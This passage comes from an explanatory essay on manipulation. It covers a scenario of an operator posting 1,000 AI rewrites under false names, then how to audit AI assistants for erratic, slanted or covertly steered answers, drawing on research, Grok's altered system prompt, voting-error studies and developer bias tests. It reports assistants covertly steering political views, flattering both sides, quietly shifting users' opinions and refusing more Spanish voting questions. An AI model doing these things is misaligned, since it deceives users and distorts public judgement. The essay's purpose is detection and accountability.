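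If the authors had instead kept the bet for two years because they believed in the scenario, the case for manipulation would be weaker. They should still have disclosed the bet, because readers who knew about it might have wondered which counterarguments the authors had left out.

Suppose an operator has an AI system rewrite the essay 1,000 times and posts each version as the work of a different analyst, with the label intact. No version contains a false claim about the economy, but an investor who comes across ten of them will think they come from ten independent analysts when they all come from one source. This is manipulation because the operator has faked a signal, even if the operator makes no trade.

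The versions are deceptive because of the false names, not because AI wrote them. A thousand versions by hired writers under false names would be just as deceptive, while a thousand under Citrini's own name would be tiresome but honest. Lin Peng and colleagues found that AI-written content helped prices absorb information between 2022 and 2024 on Seeking Alpha, an investment site that screens its articles. But on WallStreetBets, an unmoderated Reddit forum, they found that it amplified uninformed trading.

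### Choosing a response

The response should deal with whatever went wrong. In the table, each version of the essay calls for a different one.

| Version | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Not manipulation on the public evidence | Nothing official |
| Someone carelessly circulates an invented headline as current news | Distortion without manipulation | Correction |
| The authors hold an undisclosed short position but have not traded on the reaction | Possible manipulation | Disclosure, and a look at their trading records |
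| The authors secretly bet on a fall and take the profit | Manipulation under the European rule, and probably under US law if they planned a quick exit | Penalty and repayment of the profit |
| An operator posts 1,000 versions under false names | Manipulation | Removal of the accounts, plus a penalty if the operator traded |

Even when officials do nothing, others can still dispute a claim. Flight published a detailed reply within two days, and investors could compare his figures with Citrini's scenario. A regulator's correction would have been inappropriate, because Citrini had not presented the scenario as fact and nobody could yet show that it was wrong.

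A ban on such essays would also fail the four questions. A labelled scenario is hard to distinguish from acceptable work, such as the hypothetical recessions, with unemployment of about 10%, that the Federal Reserve publishes to test whether banks could survive them. A ban would discourage people from describing risks before they happen. A disclosure rule would only require an honest writer to add a sentence stating their positions.

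Only the fake accounts should be removed. Taking them down restores an accurate impression of how many people share the worry, but taking down the essay too would suppress an argument that might be right. Speed also matters because, as Fox and colleagues note, when a manipulated price corrects quickly, the harm to price accuracy is usually trivial and the main damage is to liquidity. A correction within minutes can therefore prevent most of the pricing error, while a penalty months later can only deter the next attempt.

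Accusations can do harm long before any court acts. In an April 2026 post, Citrini wrote that its hypothetical scenarios had sometimes led to death threats, which it called "semi-credible". A journalist or regulator who has found nothing worse than an unanswered question about positions should publish it as a question.

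## Judging an AI assistant that answers millions of people

The Citrini essay was a single text that anyone could reread. An AI assistant may give a million people a million different answers, and usually only the person who asked sees each one. An investigator therefore has to judge the pattern across many answers, and different causes can produce nearly the same pattern.

Suppose a state is about to vote on Measure 5, which would borrow $2 billion for a railway. Voters ask a popular assistant about it, and the assistant could be any of these:

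- **Erratic.** It gets costs, dates and rules wrong, sometimes in the railway's favour and sometimes not.
- **Slanted.** Its training material contained more enthusiasm for railways than doubt, so its answers lean towards yes. Nobody at the company knows this.
- **Steered.** Its operator has secretly told it to make the railway look good, while advertising it as impartial.
- **Openly partisan.** The Yes campaign runs it, announces this at the top of every conversation, and has it argue for a yes vote.

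Only the steered assistant is manipulating people. The erratic and slanted ones cause distortion without manipulation. The campaign's assistant is doing ordinary persuasion, which is fair as long as it says nothing false or misleading. But on a given day three of the four might tell a voter the same thing, so a screenshot of one answer can't show whether an assistant is manipulating people.

### Questions that tell them apart

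An investigator can start by asking hundreds of different questions about the measure and noting which side each wrong answer helps. If 40 answers are wrong and 32 of those favour the railway, the assistant is probably not just erratic, because a split that uneven would turn up about once in 5,500 tries if each error were equally likely to help either side. This calculation requires separate errors, so an old cost estimate that appears in 20 answers counts as one. Repeating a single question is less useful here, because an assistant can give the same wrong date a hundred times without favouring anyone.

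Mirrored questions are requests that differ only in which side they take. For example, an investigator asks for the best case for Measure 5 and then the best case against it. If the assistant gives five sources for one side and a paragraph of warnings for the other, it is treating them unequally, though the evidence may really be that lopsided. Mirrored questions also expose flattery, where an assistant tells both supporters and opponents that they are right. Such an assistant has no overall slant, but it misleads at least one group.

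Neither method shows where a slant came from. To find out, the investigator needs to compare the model with other models and, if possible, with the same model running without its operator's instructions.

| Evidence | Erratic | Slanted | Steered | Openly partisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or one-sided answers | Point both ways | Mostly point one way | Mostly point one way | Mostly point one way |
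| Other developers' models | Make different errors | Often lean the same way | Usually don't share the lean | Usually don't share the lean |
| Same model without the operator's instructions | Still erratic | Still slanted | Slant shrinks or disappears | Slant shrinks or disappears |
| What the operator tells users | That it is impartial | That it is impartial | That it is impartial, which is a lie | That it takes a side |

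If an operator steers a model through training, the instructions contain nothing to remove. The steered assistant looks like the slanted one, and only training records, internal messages or an earlier copy of the model could show the difference.

### Wrong answers about voting

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots gave voters a lot of wrong information before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Much of the evidence came from a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, whose researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI products. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have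 made someone miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. Error rates depend on the task as well as the product. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as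 48%.

This looks like the erratic assistant. Gardner reports no tendency for the errors to help one party, and a company gains nothing by telling its users the wrong voting day. But the errors still harm people who miss the deadline because of them, even if the effects balance out between parties. The errors may also affect some voters more than others. The products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

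NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed. To judge whether those lists were fair, someone would have to make the same request on behalf of voters with opposite views and compare the results, since a count of factual errors doesn't measure fairness.

### A slant that nobody ordered

The best evidence that the slanted assistant exists is Tsirtsis and colleagues' study of AI-edited posts, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The study covered 13 topics and used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after the AI's changes. For the main analysis of edited posts, the researchers kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the question, since few people would post an edit that reversed their view.

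Models from different developers mostly slanted the posts in similar directions, perhaps because their training data overlap. The opinions models expressed when asked were a poor predictor of how their edits would slant. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and on atheism they pointed in opposite directions.

The researchers' model of group opinion shows when such a slant grows. In its simplest form, an edit turns an opinion x into

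edited opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the position the AI pulls towards and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the writer's own view survives. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone and never changes position. If everyone is equally stubborn and the influence between people is balanced, then

final shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × shift from a single edit

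where λ is the weight people keep on their starting view. The invented group that drifted from 50 to 64 had λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, which gives a multiplier of about 2.9 and turns a 5-point edit into a 14-point shift. If those people had been more stubborn, with λ = 0.6, the multiplier would have been about 0.6 and the group would have moved only 3 points. So a network can shrink a slant as well as amplify it. In simulations on a real map of some 80,000 Twitter users, 60% of whom used AI to edit their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Nobody has yet measured this in a live network.

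Real users can correct an AI's edits to their writing, but they usually don't. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs on political questions, then showed them an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed the AI version 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought the writers of those paragraphs held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8). Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek mostly distorted readers' impressions of the writers in the same ways.

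Mirrored questions wouldn't reveal this distortion. If an assistant makes supporters of the railway sound keener and opponents sound angrier by the same amount, it treats both sides equally and the average view doesn't change. But everyone reading the posts thinks the state is more divided than it is.

Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the distortion. Generating several drafts and picking one that distorted less did reduce it, but users liked the results less. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to leave the distortion alone, and if they measure it and keep it for that reason, it is no longer accidental.

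### Whether users notice

People could protect themselves from a slanted assistant if they could spot it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which 1,506 people were asked to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what those people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

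A follow-up with 2,582 people, published in March 2026, used autocomplete suggestions on subjects such as the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who received AI help called it reasonable and balanced. The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, told Neuroscience News in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that explaining the bias to participants before or after the task didn't reduce the shift.

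*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible reason. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, which feels like being in control, but an opinionated assistant had already filtered the ideas they chose from.

A biased assistant may sway people even when they notice the bias. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing money between four services, with advice from a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version did roughly the reverse, cutting public safety by 6.6 points. About 54% of the people with a partisan version recognised that it was biased, and they seemed to shift about as much as those who didn't,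 although the sample was small enough to miss a modest difference. The partisan versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but differed in emphasis (the conservative version stressed safety and veterans' sacrifices, the liberal one fairness), so a detector looking for pushy language would probably have missed the bias.

One kind of warning does seem to make people harder to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources hostile to their party, and the chatbot became less persuasive. But the chatbot had been told to be truthful and was explaining what most economists think, so the warning made people resist a view with expert support. A political party could use the same warning to encourage its supporters to ignore accurate answers.

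### Grok's altered instructions

The best-documented case of a steered assistant was clumsy. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated things such as business software. VentureBeat described the claims as largely lacking evidence. MarketBeat's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) reports that the replies were nearly identical whatever people had asked. That was a strong clue that the chatbot had been steered, because skewed training data might make its answers about South Africa one-sided but would be unlikely to make it raise the subject, in nearly the same words, with someone asking about software.

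xAI confirmed that on May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

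xAI did not name the employee, show the altered wording or explain how the change got past review. Some users asked Grok and were told that a rogue employee was responsible. That answer is not evidence, because a chatbot has no access to inside information about its maker's staff and can repeat what the company has announced. xAI had already blamed its staff in February, after someone instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025).

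Whoever changed the prompt was probably manipulating people, since users took a planted message for the chatbot's own answer. VentureBeat left open whether it was a political stunt, a protest or a botched experiment. Whether xAI manipulated anyone depends on whether the change really was unauthorised, and outsiders have only the company's word that it was. People noticed the steering because it was so crude. An instruction to slant only those answers that were already about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for months.

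### What published instructions can show

Publishing the prompts let outsiders test them. Tsirtsis and colleagues used the published instructions for X's "Explain this post" button to have Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, five times each. Another model sorted the resulting 1,170 claims by stance. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% disagreed. When a post opposed abortion rights, most of the claims agreed with it and 4% disagreed. The estimated difference in agreement was 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38).

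Then they removed the instructions' four guidelines one at a time. The guideline that made the difference asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is slang for unapologetically frank). Including it widened the gap by 20 points, and without it there was no statistically significant gap. This comparison can distinguish a steered assistant from a slanted one, but here the result falls between the two. xAI chose and published the wording, but the guideline doesn't mention abortion, and there is no evidence that anyone foresaw the effect.

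Such an audit depends on the published text being accurate. In July 2025 xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts partly on a sentence in Grok's prompt. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which the company was updating by hand. He suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live, which would make the history much better evidence.

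Most developers published no system prompts to audit. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited only Anthropic and xAI with sharing theirs, and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own website and apps, but not products that other companies build on Claude, where those companies write the instructions.

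Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law would stop the slants they found, even though the Digital Services Act makes very large platforms commission independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The AI Act treats systems *intended* to influence elections as high-risk, but that description doesn't fit an assistant whose slant is accidental.

### What one point adds up to

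A small slant could still matter if enough people met it. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. If each of them moved one percentage point in the same direction, the whole population would move

0.21 × 1 = 0.21 points.

Eight weeks of covert argument produced a shift of roughly one point in the trial by Velez and colleagues, and the true effect may have been zero. In an election with five million voters, a shift of 0.21 points means 10,500 people change sides, which alters the gap by 21,000 votes. That would rarely decide an election, though Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania."

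The calculation rests on several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful:

- **Everyone who plans to use AI does so.** The poll's margin of error alone allows a range of about 18% to 24%.
- **They all use assistants with the same slant.** If the slanted one has a quarter of the users, the total falls to about 0.05 points.
- **They all move the same way.** If 60% move towards yes and 40% towards no, the net shift is only 0.04 points.
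- **A point of opinion is a point of votes.** It may be more or less, depending on how many people are near the middle.
- **AI users are as likely to vote as everyone else,** and the effect lasts until they do.
- **Nobody else is affected.** Users may pass the slant on to friends, or a rival campaign may notice it and push back.

A shared push can have an outsized effect when everyone else is evenly divided, as with the 200 voters who followed one assistant. It would also be nearly impossible to detect in polls. To get the margin of error on a change between two polls down to 0.21 points, a pollster would need to interview about 436,000 people each time, so an investigator will learn much more by testing the assistant.

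We can put plain errors on the same scale. In the AP-NORC poll, 12% of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. If each asked one question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about 0.7% of adults would receive such an answer. The real share is probably lower if most of them use one of the more accurate products, and many would check the answer elsewhere. Even so, ordinary mistakes seem to deserve at least as much attention before an election as a hidden one-point slant.

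### What developers promise and how they score

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models' behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, forbids it to lie or to create false impressions with true statements or selective framing. Claude is also meant to give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on them. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the company's models to mislead people by deliberately withholding facts that would change their understanding, or to steer them towards an agenda. On paper, both sets of rules forbid the ten true sentences that misled the investor in the battery maker.

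The companies' own tests are narrower. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) and scored how often each model treated the two sides alike. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) and ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of responses, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28%. This doesn't necessarily break the rules, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to include the other side's case.

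In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to highly charged. They stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. But most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred is political, it could be as high as 1%.

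Both companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are more useful for judging the tests than for choosing a product today. Each company wrote its own questions and used one of its own models to grade the answers, and a grader that shares a slant is unlikely to detect it. A model can also treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate: Claude did well on mirrored requests in 2025, but in 2026 it was wrong or outdated on a third of the nonprofit's voting questions. An outside group with its own questions and human graders could better check the promises.

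### Whether anything counts as neutral

Some critics think these tests cannot work, because measuring a slant requires a neutral answer to compare it with, and people who disagree about politics also disagree about what is neutral. In the same study as the budget experiment, the control version of GPT-3.5 declined to take a side on 76% of the statements in a political quiz. Yet when Fisher and colleagues had people discuss little-known policies with it, both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the liberal position on the policies that liberals usually favour. The chatbot may have been subtly biased, or people may tend to like an obscure policy, such as a wildlife law, once they learn about it. To choose between those explanations, someone has to decide what a well-informed person would think.

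In a 2025 position paper, Fisher and a different group of colleagues accepted that true political neutrality in AI is impossible, but argued that developers can approximate it. Much of an investigator's work doesn't require true neutrality. Investigators can compare an edited post with the writer's own draft, and an assistant steered by an operator with the same model without the operator's instructions. Whether an assistant gives the correct registration deadline doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Mirrored questions test only whether the assistant treats two sides alike, though someone still has to decide which questions have two sides that deserve equal treatment.

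The objection is strongest when an assistant is slanted by accident and the question depends on values. If its answers make people slightly more favourable to public borrowing, no experiment can establish that they now favour it too much. An investigator can report which way the answers lean, by how much, and against what benchmark, such as the average of several models or the balance of expert opinion. Calling the lean a fault requires a political judgement, and an investigator who makes one should say so.

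### When people ask about shares

People also ask these assistants what to buy, and all four kinds appear here too. An erratic assistant misreads a company's revenue, a slanted one recommends famous companies too often, a steered one recommends whatever earns its operator a fee, and a company's own chatbot openly recommends its shares. In the stock calls described earlier, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek nearly always agreed on "buy", so agreement between models may only reflect a shared tendency.

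A better test is to change the company's name. The investigator gives the assistant the battery maker's accounts 200 times under its real name and 200 times under an invented one. If the assistant recommends buying 70% of the time with the real name and 45% with the invented one, the name is affecting the answer, because the accounts are the same. If removing the broker's instructions closes the gap, the instructions caused it. If the gap remains, and other developers' models show it too, the most likely cause is what the models learned about the company in training. That could include real information missing from the accounts, so the investigator should ask the assistant for its reasons and check them.

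An assistant that can trade poses a greater risk, because its answer can become an order without anyone reading it. If 200,000 customers let their agents invest $500 each and the agents all pick the same small company, they could place $100 million of buy orders within minutes. In June 2026, soon after Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' AI agents, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to ask for the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice from AI agents. Their concerns were investor protection, market integrity, brokers' duties and the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

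Responsibility for a slant is harder to assign when customers choose their own AI agent than when they use a broker's chatbot. A developer trains the agent, another company may write its instructions, and the broker carries out the trade. The slant could come from the customer's choice of agent, its training or its instructions, and the broker might profit from it without having caused it. But brokers record every order, so if the agent's operator has kept its logs, an investigator can match each recommendation to the trade that followed. Someone studying an election can't do this with votes because the ballot is secret.
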